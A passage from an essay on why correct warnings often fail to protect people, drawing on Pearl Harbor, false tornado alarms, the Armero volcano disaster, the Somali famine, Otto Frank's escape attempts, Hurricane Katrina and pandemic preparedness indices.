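In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, 2020), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander applied similar reasoning to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 20 February 2020, a group of superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for forecasters with excellent records, put the chance of 200,000 cases within a month at only 3%. The stock market had reached a record high eight days earlier. Alexander concluded that the scale of the pandemic was very hard to predict. He blamed journalists and officials for treating "probably not a disaster" as if it meant "no need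 to prepare", rather than for failing to predict the scale. If they thought there was even a 10% chance of a catastrophe, he wrote, that should have been the headline.

He had seen the same difference in a survey of an internet forum on probabilistic reasoning. Many of its regular users had paid to have their brains frozen after death, in case a future civilisation could revive them. The regulars put the chance of this working at 12%, slightly lower than the 15% given by a comparison group with no interest in the procedure, but those who signed up thought a 12% chance was worth the price.

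Alexander particularly admires the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who was urging people to prepare for the coronavirus in February 2020. She had raised a similar alarm about Ebola in 2014, quoting an official projection of a million cases by the end of that year. There were about 30,000. Alexander does not count this against her, because she said only that a disaster might happen and that people should prepare for it. But any alarmist could make that defence, and it is a good one only if the warner says roughly how likely the disaster is and recommends precautions worth taking at that likelihood. The journalist Kelsey Piper came closer to this. On 6 February she wrote that the virus would probably not become a nightmare pandemic, then advised readers to buy food and other essentials.

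The argument works best for inexpensive precautions, such as stocking up on food. Alexander extends it to quarantines and bans on large gatherings without estimating what they cost. His 10% is an illustration, not a forecast. If the probability were 3%, closing a country's concert halls would make sense only if it cost less than 3% of the harm it would prevent. A government that followed this rule would also have to close them for many outbreaks that then died out.

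### Signals and noise

After a disaster, people usually find that somebody had good evidence of it beforehand. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, American codebreakers were reading secret Japanese messages, and Washington could predict most of Japan's diplomatic moves. In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Wohlstetter (1962) gave the classic explanation of why this did not help. She called the evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence "noise". Historians can easily pick out the signals because they already know which attack to look for. At the time, other reports suggested that Japan might strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, and earlier alerts that came to nothing had made Americans less vigilant. The evidence was also scattered across several agencies.

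At least two officers foresaw the danger to Pearl Harbor. In March 1941, Major General Martin and Rear Admiral Bellinger, who were responsible for the air defence of Hawaii, wrote that a fast Japanese force might arrive "with no prior warning from our intelligence service". But they were describing a possibility and could not give a date. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in a foreword to Wohlstetter's book that people cannot rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

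*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models whether the navy's analysts could have justified an alert before Pearl Harbor without being sure of an attack. American listening stations last heard from the Japanese aircraft carriers on 26 November, and some analysts reported the silence that followed as "nothing to indicate" that the fleet had left home waters. The model treats the silence as evidence, because a force on its way to surprise Hawaii would probably keep quiet, whereas ships near Japan's Pacific island territories normally produced a lot of radio traffic.

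Even with the silence, an attack on Hawaii looked unlikely. The model initially puts the chance that the carriers were bound for Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, at 9.5%, compared with 85.5% for Manila Bay in the Philippines. Even on 6 December, it puts the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at only 2.5%. Yet under the model, Oahu should be alerted on 2 December, five days before the attack, while the fleet is assumed to need only two.

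Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that an alert is one hundred-thousandth as harmful as an attack without warning. They admit that they based this figure only on their own sense of history. At that ratio, even a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack would justify an alert, so the result depends heavily on this assumption. They also assume that each alert does the same harm, however many there are. But a commander who sent the fleet to sea at every such chance would lose a great deal of training time, and the crews might stop taking the alerts seriously.

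In May 1973, Israel's military command thought an attack was more likely than it did that October, but no attack came. According to Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility in arguments with intelligence officers because of this mistake. He was right in October but could not persuade his colleagues. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

Betts argues that failures to act on true warnings are inevitable because the evidence is always ambiguous, leaders have little time to study it, and they often dismiss correct estimates. He thinks the usual remedies create new problems. For example, analysts who always report the worst case will raise many false alarms. He also repeats a story about a retired official who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worriers predicted war, and every year he told them they were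 wrong. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right about 96% of the time but failed to foresee either world war.

Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes Betts's view as the paradox that accurate signals always exist before a major failure, yet failures cannot be avoided. The two claims are easier to reconcile if one remembers that there were also signals of attacks that never happened, which people rarely write about.

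Even if some failures are inevitable, better warning systems can make them rarer. After American forecasters installed Doppler radar, the share of tornadoes they warned of rose from 35% to 60%, and expected deaths per tornado fell by about 45%. This is strong evidence against concluding from Betts that improvement is hopeless. Betts does not go that far himself, and a CIA review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, reports that he rejects a "zero defects" standard because it gets in the way of useful reform. Tornado forecasters also have an easier task than intelligence analysts, because they can learn from hundreds of tornadoes a year and don't face adversaries who try to deceive them.

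### Do false alarms stop people responding?

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and many forecasters worry that people will learn to ignore the warnings.

In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found some support for this by comparing tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between places, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. In the 2018 floods in western Japan, municipalities that had received more false alarms also had more casualties and larger losses. Neither comparison included data on what people did when they heard a warning, so something else about these places may explain part of the difference.

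Surveys conflict on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) notes that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no such cry-wolf effect. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves. Yet respondents did not seem to know how common false alarms were. Nearly 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings were false in most places. People who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act than the rest. Trainor and colleagues believe their result is the first direct quantitative evidence that false alarms reduce protective action,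 but they urge caution until further research confirms it. It also remains unclear how false alarms could change what people do without changing how common they think false alarms are.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's actual false-alarm ratio and whether people protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But false alarms made up 87% of warnings in the average respondent's county, and about 30% of respondents lived where every recorded warning had been false. So few respondents had received reliable warnings that the survey may have been unable to detect their benefit.

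*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) studied 997 residents of Japan's Kyushu region. Those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, the opposite of what Lim and her colleagues had found. The effect was weaker among people who felt pleased or relieved when a flood did not arrive.

LeClerc and Joslyn isolated the effect of false alarms in an experiment where participants decided whether to salt roads against ice, with advice from a computer program. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), participants were less likely to follow the advice when 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were. The effect was moderate. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect,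 because reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Both results could be true if adding false alarms reduces trust but removing them does little to restore it.

False alarms probably do reduce people's response to warnings, but by much less than the fable suggests. Whether forecasters should accept more false alarms depends on the size of this effect. Suppose forecasters warn of 60% of tornadoes and 80% of people take shelter when warned, so that 48% of the people in a tornado's path are protected. If the forecasters become less strict, they might warn of 90% of tornadoes but raise so many false alarms that only 60% of people respond. This still protects more people than before, 54%, and would do so unless the response fell below about 53%.

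People who distrust an alarm may still respond to it, but only after checking whether it is real. In Carnation, Washington, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure went off by mistake many times. One resident told Nautilus that if she heard it again, she would feel a rush of panic but wait to find out whether it was real. Spending two minutes checking is sensible if the water would take an hour to arrive, but it could kill her if the water would take only ten minutes.

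Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings*, think that people will tolerate false alarms if they understand the reasons for them. They write about Wellington, New Zealand, where hundreds of people evacuated in 2026 ahead of a huge swell that did only limited damage. Critics in the press and on social media asked whether the authorities had overreacted. The waves were as extreme as forecast, and one buoy recorded a height of about ten metres, but the flooding also depended on the tide and the shape of the coast. Eaves and colleagues recommend that officials publish a review after each emergency, explaining what they knew and why they acted. This would at least help people to distinguish a bad forecast from a reasonable precaution. They also claim that research generally finds false alarms don't make people less likely to respond if they understand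 the basis for the warning, but the evidence is more mixed than that.

### Armero, 1985

The Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz became restless in late 1984, about a year before it destroyed the town of Armero. In early October 1985, the national geological survey completed a hazard map showing Armero in the path of mudflows, which form when an eruption melts the ice on a volcano's summit. Mud from the volcano had killed about 1,000 people in the valley in 1845. Newspapers published versions of the map, but many residents never saw it, and business interests objected to it.

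The volcano began to emit ash at about three in the afternoon on 13 November. The head of the geological survey recommended an evacuation, but he could not order one and had to pass his advice to the civil defence authorities. An emergency committee met from about five until seven. Ash was falling on Armero by then, and local officials told people to stay calm and remain indoors. In the early evening, the regional Red Cross told the town to evacuate, but a storm had cut the power and no general evacuation took place. The main eruption began just after nine. The mud reached Armero at about half past eleven and killed more than 20,000 of its roughly 29,000 inhabitants, although higher ground was within walking distance.

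In *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz Volcano Catastrophe* (1990), the volcanologist Barry Voight concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the economic and political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm. They were waiting for the last safe moment to leave, which the scientists could not identify even though they had foreseen the hazard accurately.

An official can have a reason to delay an evacuation that is in residents' interest. Suppose a town would lose 1 unit by evacuating and 100 units in a disaster if it had not evacuated. It should evacuate if the chance of disaster is above 1%. Now suppose the official would lose 10 units of reputation for ordering an unnecessary evacuation, but only 20 for failing to order a necessary one, because others would share the blame. An official who cared only about their own position would wait until the chance was above one in three.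 At any chance between 1% and 33%, they would therefore wait even though the town should evacuate. The regional governor also appointed Colombian mayors at that time, which gave them a further reason not to act alone.

Officials may overestimate how harshly people will judge a false alarm in the long run. In 1976, the French authorities evacuated more than 70,000 people from around La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, but the large eruption they feared never came. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that later assessments found the evacuation justified, whereas failures to warn people about Nevado del Ruiz and other volcanoes have drawn lasting criticism. But officials face the public long before those assessments appear.

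### Somalia, 2011

The forecasters of the Somali famine had far more time. In August 2010, the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network warned that a La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific, was likely to bring drought to the region. The October to December rains failed. In March 2011, the network warned that famine was possible in parts of southern Somalia if the April to June rains were also poor. Those rains were poor too, and the United Nations declared a famine in two regions on 20 July. Large amounts of new aid money began to arrive only around that time.

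Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated in 2013 that about 258,000 more people died between October 2010 and April 2012 than would have died otherwise, and that about half of them were children under five. Deaths were highest between May and October 2011, at about 30,000 a month, so the declaration came after the worst period had begun.

The forecasters did not control the aid budgets. Somalia's transitional government had little power outside parts of the capital. Al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group, controlled most of the famine area. It had banned the UN's World Food Programme and later denied that there was a famine. The United States listed al-Shabaab as a terrorist organisation, and aid agencies feared prosecution if the group seized their supplies. The US government eased its rules only after the famine declaration.

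Rob Bailey, in the Chatham House report *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012), argued that donor governments had stronger political reasons to wait than to act early. A government that paid for aid in March might look wasteful if the rains came, or face a scandal if al-Shabaab stole the aid. If it waited for pictures of starving children, voters would support the spending, and few people would hold any one donor responsible for the delay. Donors could also defend waiting because the March warning depended on rain that had not yet failed. But much of the early money would have done some good even without a famine, because poor families could have used cash or animal feed in a mediocre season too.

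Somalis would therefore have benefited less from more accurate forecasts than from money that agencies could spend as soon as a forecast crossed an agreed threshold. Even with that money, al-Shabaab would have blocked some deliveries.

### Warnings about oneself

Seers also receive warnings and have the same trouble deciding which to believe. John Barker, an English psychiatrist, became interested in premonitions after the Aberfan disaster of October 1966, when a heap of coal waste slid onto a Welsh village and killed 144 people, most of them schoolchildren. He appealed in the London *Evening Standard* for people who had foreseen it and received 76 replies. In January 1967, he and the newspaper's science correspondent, Peter Fairley, opened the Premonitions Bureau, which asked the public to send in premonitions before the events they described. Barker hoped it might become an early warning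 system.

The Premonitions Bureau recorded predictions in advance, which was better than collecting them after a disaster, when people may misremember what they dreamed. But its results were not evidence of precognition. According to Sam Knight's *The Premonitions Bureau* (2022), it collected more than 700 predictions and counted about 3% as correct, most of them from two people. Many predictions were vague, newspapers report disasters every week, and nobody had worked out how many matches to expect by chance. As a warning system, the bureau would have produced more than thirty false alarms for each correct warning, and nobody could have known which warning was correct until afterwards.

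The bureau's two leading contributors also warned Barker about his own safety. Alan Hencher, a telephone operator, told him in 1967 that his life might be in danger, and Lorna Middleton, a music teacher, wrote to him early in 1968 about a vision that seemed to mean he was in danger. Barker died of a brain haemorrhage that August, aged 44.

Barker's story is weak evidence that anyone foresaw his death. If 200 men of his age had received similar warnings from people who were only guessing, about one would have died within eighteen months, and people would remember that case. Barker also had good reason to doubt the warnings, because the bureau's success rate was low. Even if he had believed them, he would not have known what to do, because they named neither a date nor an illness. In 1968, doctors had no scanner that could safely search a healthy man's brain for a weak blood vessel. Believing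 the warnings might even have harmed him. Barker had written a book, *Scared to Death*, about people who seemed to have died because they believed predictions of their own deaths.

Most people say they would not want to be warned of some misfortunes. In *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero reported surveys of about 1,000 adults each in Germany and Spain. Between 85% and 90% did not want to know about coming misfortunes, such as when their partner would die or whether their marriage would end in divorce. Between 40% and 70% did not want to know about pleasant events, such as what they would get for Christmas. Only about 1% consistently wanted to know everything.

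Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero call this deliberate ignorance and explain it by the regret people expect to feel if they learn something terrible. Those who preferred not to know were more averse to risk in general and bought life insurance more often, so they were not simply careless about the future. Older people were less willing than younger ones to learn when they would die.

These findings may not apply to warnings that people can act on, because the questions were hypothetical and offered certain knowledge of events that the respondents mostly could not prevent. Someone who does not want to know the date of their death may still want to hear a flood siren. In Howard's theory, information can never make an ideal chooser worse off, but this considers only how information affects their decisions. It leaves out the distress of spending twenty years dreading a date.

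People show a similar reluctance in real decisions when nothing can prevent the harm. Huntington's disease is an inherited, incurable brain disorder, and a genetic test can show whether someone with an affected parent will develop it. Fewer than a quarter of those at risk take the test. The result could still affect whether they have children, when they retire and how they spend their savings, so people who decline the test keep their hope but lose the chance to plan around the result.

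## Why do plans based on a correct forecast still fail?

Someone who believes a warning as short as "there will be another battle here" still has to decide where to go, by which route and in what order, and whose permission to get. They also have to predict what other people will do in the meantime. They can be wrong about any of these even though the forecast is right.

A plan with seven necessary and independent steps, each 90% likely to work, succeeds only 48% of the time (0.9⁷), because the chances multiply, as they did for the six steps from prediction to safety. For the whole plan to be 90% reliable, each step would have to be about 98.5% reliable.

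The result changes if the steps share a danger. Suppose that one event, such as a war, has a 10% chance of happening and would ruin all seven steps, and that nothing else can go wrong. Each step is still 90% reliable, but now the whole plan is too, because the steps either all fail or all succeed. However, shared dangers make backups less useful, since a backup helps only if it works when the original has failed.

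| Plan with seven steps, each 90% reliable | Chance that it works |
|---|---|
| Independent steps, no backups | 48% |
| Independent steps, plus a second complete plan of the same kind | 73% |
| Independent steps, each with an independent backup that is also 90% reliable | 93% |
| Independent steps, each with a backup that fails half the time when it is needed | 70% |
| One event threatens every step, no backups | 90% |
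| One event threatens every step and every backup | 90% |

Having a backup for each part of a plan is safer than having a second complete plan. One fault in each of two complete plans ruins both, but someone with a backup for every part can replace whichever part fails. This works only if the backup fits the rest of the plan. A second driver can replace the first, but a visa for a different country may not replace the original.

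Backups can also cause problems. Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to the work of risk scholars, describes the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that major accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complicated and "tightly coupled", where a fault in one part spreads quickly to others because there is no slack between them. Extra safety features make such a system more complicated, which creates new ways for it to fail, and they can encourage managers to take more risks. Critics find the theory vague and hard to test, but its advice about slack is also useful for plans, since a family that allows two days for a one-day journey can miss a train and still arrive on time.

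### Wilmer McLean moves house

In July 1861, the armies of the American Civil War fought their first major battle near Wilmer McLean's home at Manassas, Virginia. The Confederate general P. G. T. Beauregard used the house as his headquarters, according to the National Park Service. In April 1865, the Confederate commander, Robert E. Lee, surrendered to Ulysses S. Grant in McLean's new house in the village of Appomattox Court House. In the popular version, McLean is a farmer who moved to escape the war but encountered it again at his new home.

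According to the National Park Service, he decided to move only around the time of the second battle at Manassas, a year after the first, when he was a merchant speculating in sugar. The National Archives' *The Civil War Ends at Appomattox Court House* gives two motives. A Union cannonball had landed in his fireplace, and he wanted his family out of danger. He was also selling sugar to the Confederacy, mostly in southern Virginia, and the Union army's presence in the north of the state made this almost impossible. The Archives dates the 120-mile move to the spring of 1863, while a Park Service account of the family puts it in late 1863 or early 1864.

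McLean had good reason to think that the armies would return to Manassas, since they already had. Nobody could have known in 1863 where they would be in April 1865, because that depended on two more years of fighting. The move mostly achieved his aims, since his family spent at least a year away from the front and he was closer to his customers. People remember him because of the coincidence, while families who moved just as far and never saw the war again did not become famous for it.

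His more lasting trouble was financial. In 1867 he had to sell the house to pay his debts. He had made money by supplying the Confederacy, so he probably had less to fear from another cannonball than from a Confederate defeat, which moving to a quieter village could not protect him from.

### Otto Frank's two attempts to escape

Otto Frank, a German Jew, moved his family to Amsterdam in 1933, the year the Nazis took power, according to HuffPost. He had recognised the danger early, but Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940.

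By then he was also trying to reach the United States. According to *German bombs and US bureaucrats* (Erbelding and Broek, 2018), he needed a place on the waiting list, official records for each family member, an American sponsor with proof of income, ship tickets, a medical examination and an interview at the consulate in Rotterdam. If he received the visas, he would have four months to use them and would still need permission to leave the Netherlands and to cross any country on the way to a port.

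He applied in 1938. The United States allowed 27,370 people born in Germany and Austria to immigrate each year, and by June 1939 the waiting list had reached 309,782 names, more than eleven years' worth, up from about five years' worth a year earlier. Two of his wife Edith's brothers, who must have applied before him, reached America in 1939.

On 14 May 1940, the bombing of Rotterdam destroyed the American consulate, including its application files and the waiting list. Applicants could recover their places by producing their old receipts, but Frank does not seem to have done so. In 1941 he asked for help from a university friend, Nathan Straus, who ran the US Housing Authority. Straus and Edith's brothers offered to sponsor the family. But from 1 July, the State Department refused visas to anyone with close relatives remaining in German-occupied countries and sent every application to a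 committee in Washington. That month, the Rotterdam consulate closed on German orders, and Frank could not cross occupied Europe to reach another.

Otto Frank then tried to get a visa from Cuba. According to YIVO's *The Otto Frank File*, the Cuban government issued one for him alone on 1 December 1941, but cancelled it on 11 December, the day Germany declared war on the United States. The family's American application never got as far as an interview, so the American government never formally refused them. They went into hiding in July 1942, and the Nazis later found them. Otto survived, but Edith died at Auschwitz, and Anne and her sister Margot died at Bergen-Belsen.

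Frank's two attempts failed for different reasons. In 1933 he could move but did not know which countries Germany would invade. The Netherlands was a reasonable choice, since it had stayed neutral in the First World War. If he had known Germany would invade it, he might have gone further, as McLean might have if he had known where Lee would surrender. By 1941 Frank knew what he needed, and a better forecast would not have helped him. He lacked an open consulate, a way to reach a port and a government willing to admit his family.

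The steps in his plan were also far from independent, because the war affected several of them at once. It destroyed the consulate's files, made American officials suspicious of refugees, disrupted shipping and ended his chance of using Cuba, which was his backup. In June 1939, 61 ships carrying Jewish refugees reached New York, but only 14 did in June 1941, nearly all from Lisbon. The United States filled only 62% of its German quota in 1941. Far more people wanted to leave, but few could complete all the other steps. The queue had been the main obstacle in 1939, but by 1941 a place at the front of it might not have been enough.

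### The hurricane that officials rehearsed

Planners in New Orleans had better information than either man. In July 2004, more than 300 officials met for eight days in Baton Rouge to plan for Hurricane Pam, an imaginary, slow-moving storm that would flood New Orleans, much of which lies below sea level. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. In *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, Beriwal (2006) compared the two storms for a Senate committee.

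| | Projected for Pam | Katrina, as known in January 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Depth of water in New Orleans | 10 to 20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas |
| Flood walls and levees | Water flows over them | They broke |
| People in public shelters before the storm | Over 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| Buildings lost | 233,986 collapsed | 250,000 homes destroyed |
| Hospitals | 15% affected across 13 parishes (counties) | All affected in New Orleans |
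| Share of people who left in advance | 36% | 80% to 90% |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | About 1,100, with over 3,000 people missing |

The physical forecast was very good. Its largest errors were being too pessimistic about how many people would leave and how many would die. Pam's planners assumed that 64% of people would stay, but only 10% to 20% did. If deaths had been proportional to the number who stayed, Pam's total would have fallen to between about 9,600 and 19,200, still far above the real figure. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) put deaths at more than 1,500 across all the affected states. So the planners probably also overestimated how many of those who stayed would drown, or underestimated the rescuers. Katrina also moved faster than Pam, which would have made its flooding less deadly.

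The officials never finished the plan. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report, Louisiana first asked for money in 2000, after a near miss in 1998, and got it in 2004. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, then judged the proposal too expensive, so the state's planners cut six topics. One was evacuation before the storm, which witnesses said they cut because other plans already covered it. A later session had to wait because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. According to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee, said the exercise was originally meant to simulate an evacuation from a storm that broke the levees, but budget cuts led to a milder storm. When Katrina struck, the planners had also not yet reached security, communications, command, or how to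 reunite families.

Transport was the most damaging gap. FEMA had known since 2002 that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport of their own. The planners wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a storm arrived, but in late July 2005 they reported being "less than 10% done" with planning how to move people. The city had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers, and no level of government arranged the rest. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan to FEMA on 27 August, two days before Katrina came ashore and about when the buses should have been in place.

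The Pam planners had designed a "lily-pad" rescue system, in which boats and helicopters would take people to the nearest high ground and other vehicles would then carry them to medical centres. Rescuers saved tens of thousands of people this way. But the vehicles needed for the second step did not come, so many of those people waited for days on dry ground without food or water.

The Senate chapter nevertheless concludes that the exercise improved the response, and would have improved it much more if it had been finished earlier. Beriwal goes further, suggesting that officials pressed harder for evacuation because they had seen Pam's projected death toll. Her company ran the exercise, so she had an interest in its success. She also credits accurate weather forecasts and heavy news coverage, which seem more likely to have persuaded a million people to leave. Oddly, the evacuation, which the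 exercise left out, went much better than the part of the response it covered. Most residents could leave in their own cars without waiting for any agency, while the people on the high ground needed several agencies to act in the right order.

### Does general preparation work?

General preparation may work better than a plan that depends on foreseeing every detail, but it can also fail. In October 2019, a few weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first, with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second. Two years later, as *Toward better pandemic preparedness* (Patel and Sridhar, 2021) pointed out, the United States had the highest reported death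 toll in the world, at more than 700,000.

NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reported that no country, including the United States, was fully prepared and that the average score was 40.2. Early in the pandemic, NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* added that the United States ranked 175th for access to healthcare and had scored zero for public confidence in government.

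An overall score can hide weaknesses like these because it is an average, so excellent laboratories can offset poor access to doctors. In an epidemic they may not, because a test does not help someone who cannot afford to see a doctor or does not believe the result. Six scores of 90 and one of zero average 77, but a plan with seven necessary steps fails if one of them cannot work. Public trust is not strictly necessary, since some people follow advice from a government they distrust, but a country with a high average can still be unlikely to control an epidemic.

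A country's total deaths are also a poor test of the index, because large countries have more people who can die and careful ones count more of the deaths. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19*, reviewed twelve studies of deaths. Countries with higher scores had more deaths in seven studies and fewer in three, and there was no clear link in three. One study is counted twice because its result reversed during the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found the same reversal in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, where higher scores went with higher death rates at first but with lower ones by July 2021.

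In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to remove the distortions. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, so that countries with poor testing would not look safer than they were. They then compared each country's figure with the one expected for its age structure. Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and deaths changed from 0.11, a very weak link between higher scores and more deaths, to −0.39, a moderate link between higher scores and fewer deaths. The moderate link remained after they allowed for income. On this measure, 62 countries did better than the United States, according to NTI's *New Study Shows Robust Pandemic Preparedness Strongly Linked to Lower COVID-19 Mortality*. That is a poor result for the country the index ranked first, though the United States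 still did better than about 120 others.

There are reasons to be cautious about the link between higher preparedness scores and fewer excess deaths. It disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Some of the researchers came from NTI, and their main analysis used scores from 2021, which the index's makers had updated after the pandemic began. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, avoided the last problem by using the 2019 scores. They estimated that a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people would have had about 27 fewer if it had scored ten points higher, after allowing for income and corruption. But Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that in 59 countries the link mostly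 faded when they analyzed rich and poorer countries separately. This suggests that much of what the index measures is whether a country is rich and well run. It doesn't prove that preparation was useless, because splitting so few countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect.

In Ledesma and colleagues' study, the effectiveness of a country's government had a correlation of −0.60 with deaths, compared with −0.27 for having emergency plans and −0.12 for practising them, a figure too weak to distinguish from chance. These correlations are not adjusted for income, but they fit what happened in New Orleans, where officials had a draft plan and could not get it carried out. An international panel that reviewed the pandemic wanted future measures to identify the points "at which coordination structures and decision-making may fail", according to *Does it matter that standard preparedness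 indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*.

### Precautions that do not depend on the details

Disaster researchers divide the causes of harm into categories that help explain which precautions still work when a forecast gets a detail wrong. In Cooke's account, a hazard is something that could do damage, such as an earthquake. Exposure is who and what is in its way, such as a village in an earthquake zone. Vulnerability is whatever makes them likely to suffer, such as badly built houses. The harm also depends on people's skills and resources, and on what they do in the emergency. The categories overlap, and Cooke warns against plugging numbers into them as if they formed an equation.

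A forecast usually describes only the hazard, and it is most likely to be wrong about the details. People can often reduce their exposure or vulnerability without knowing those details. In New Orleans, the hazard differed from the one in the exercise because the levees broke instead of letting water over the top. But the 100,000 people without transport were vulnerable either way, and buses would have helped them in both cases. Buses were therefore a robust precaution, meaning one that helps across many versions of a disaster. McLean's move was less robust because it reduced his family's exposure to fighting in one place but left his income just as vulnerable to a Confederate defeat. For Frank, moving across the Atlantic in the 1930s would have been more robust than moving to Amsterdam, because it would have protected his family whichever European countries Germany invaded. It would also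 have been much harder to arrange.

A robust precaution, which works fairly well against any disaster, is seldom the best one against the disaster that comes. Suppose that 100 people in a town will die in a flood unless somebody helps them. A plan designed for one kind of flood would save 90 of them in that kind of flood and nobody in any other. General precautions would save 50 in any flood. The specific plan saves more people on average if its designers are more than 56% sure which kind is coming. If the general precautions would save only 20, that threshold falls to 22%.

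Planning for one specific threat can be worth the risk. Boyd and colleagues found that island countries and territories averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, compared with 193 elsewhere, and that their index scores made no clear difference. They attribute this largely to border controls, which kept the virus out of places with weak health systems. Closing borders seems to have done more than all-round preparation against an infection that arrives with travellers, though it would be useless against an earthquake. Islands have other advantages that may explain part of the gap, and a country with long land borders could not easily copy what they did.

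The Pam exercise also produced specific measures that a general plan might have missed. Its planners estimated that a flood would displace about 252,000 schoolchildren, realised nobody had a plan for teaching them, and began to write one. Katrina displaced more than 247,000. The planners also chose three university sites for emergency medical centres. Officials opened two of them, and the New Orleans airport served as another. By Beriwal's count, almost 100,000 people passed through two of these centres.

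Planners can sometimes combine general and specific measures, because the details of a hazard often become clearer as it approaches. A city can hire buses and train drivers years before it knows which storm it will need them for, then choose the pick-up points and the road out once forecasters can see the storm's track. The general measures take longest and have to come first. On 27 August 2005, FEMA's briefing slides showed Katrina heading directly for New Orleans, and the agency predicted that it would be worse than Pam, but two days was not enough time to find 1,200 drivers.

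## When has foresight protected people?

Two days' notice of Hurricane Katrina was enough for about a million people to evacuate. Nobody can say how many of them the forecast saved, because there was no identical storm without a forecast to compare it with. Economists get around this problem by studying forecast errors across many storms. If people use forecasts to protect themselves, they should suffer more harm where the forecast was too mild than where the same weather was forecast accurately.

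### Storms that were worse than forecast

Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, tested this with all 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland United States from 2005 to 2022. They reconstructed the official wind forecasts for each county for the last three days before each landfall and calculated their errors. They compared damage in counties that had similar wind and rain but different forecast errors, allowing for lasting differences between counties.

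When a forecast underestimated a hurricane's wind speed by 8 to 10 metres per second, enough to place the storm one or two categories too low on the usual five-point scale, a county suffered about $220 million more damage than it would have with an accurate forecast. An underestimate of 4 to 6 metres per second added $47 million. A forecast cannot change the wind, so the most likely explanation is that people who expected a weaker storm prepared less. Federal spending fits this explanation, since counties with forecast winds above 30 metres per second received $36 million more for evacuations, temporary flood barriers and other emergency measures than counties with hardly any wind forecast. But the researchers had no separate data on storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore, and an unexpectedly high surge could account for some of the extra damage.

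They also calculated what greater accuracy is worth. Write σ for the typical size of a forecast error (its standard deviation) and β for the extra cost that comes with each unit of squared error. Errors are squared because large ones do disproportionate harm. Then:

Value of reducing σ by one unit = 2σβ

For a county with hurricane-force winds, β is $5.49 million and σ averages 1.4 metres per second, so the value is about $15 million per hurricane. A typical year's progress reduces σ by 0.046 metres per second, which is worth about $700,000 to such a county each time a hurricane hits.

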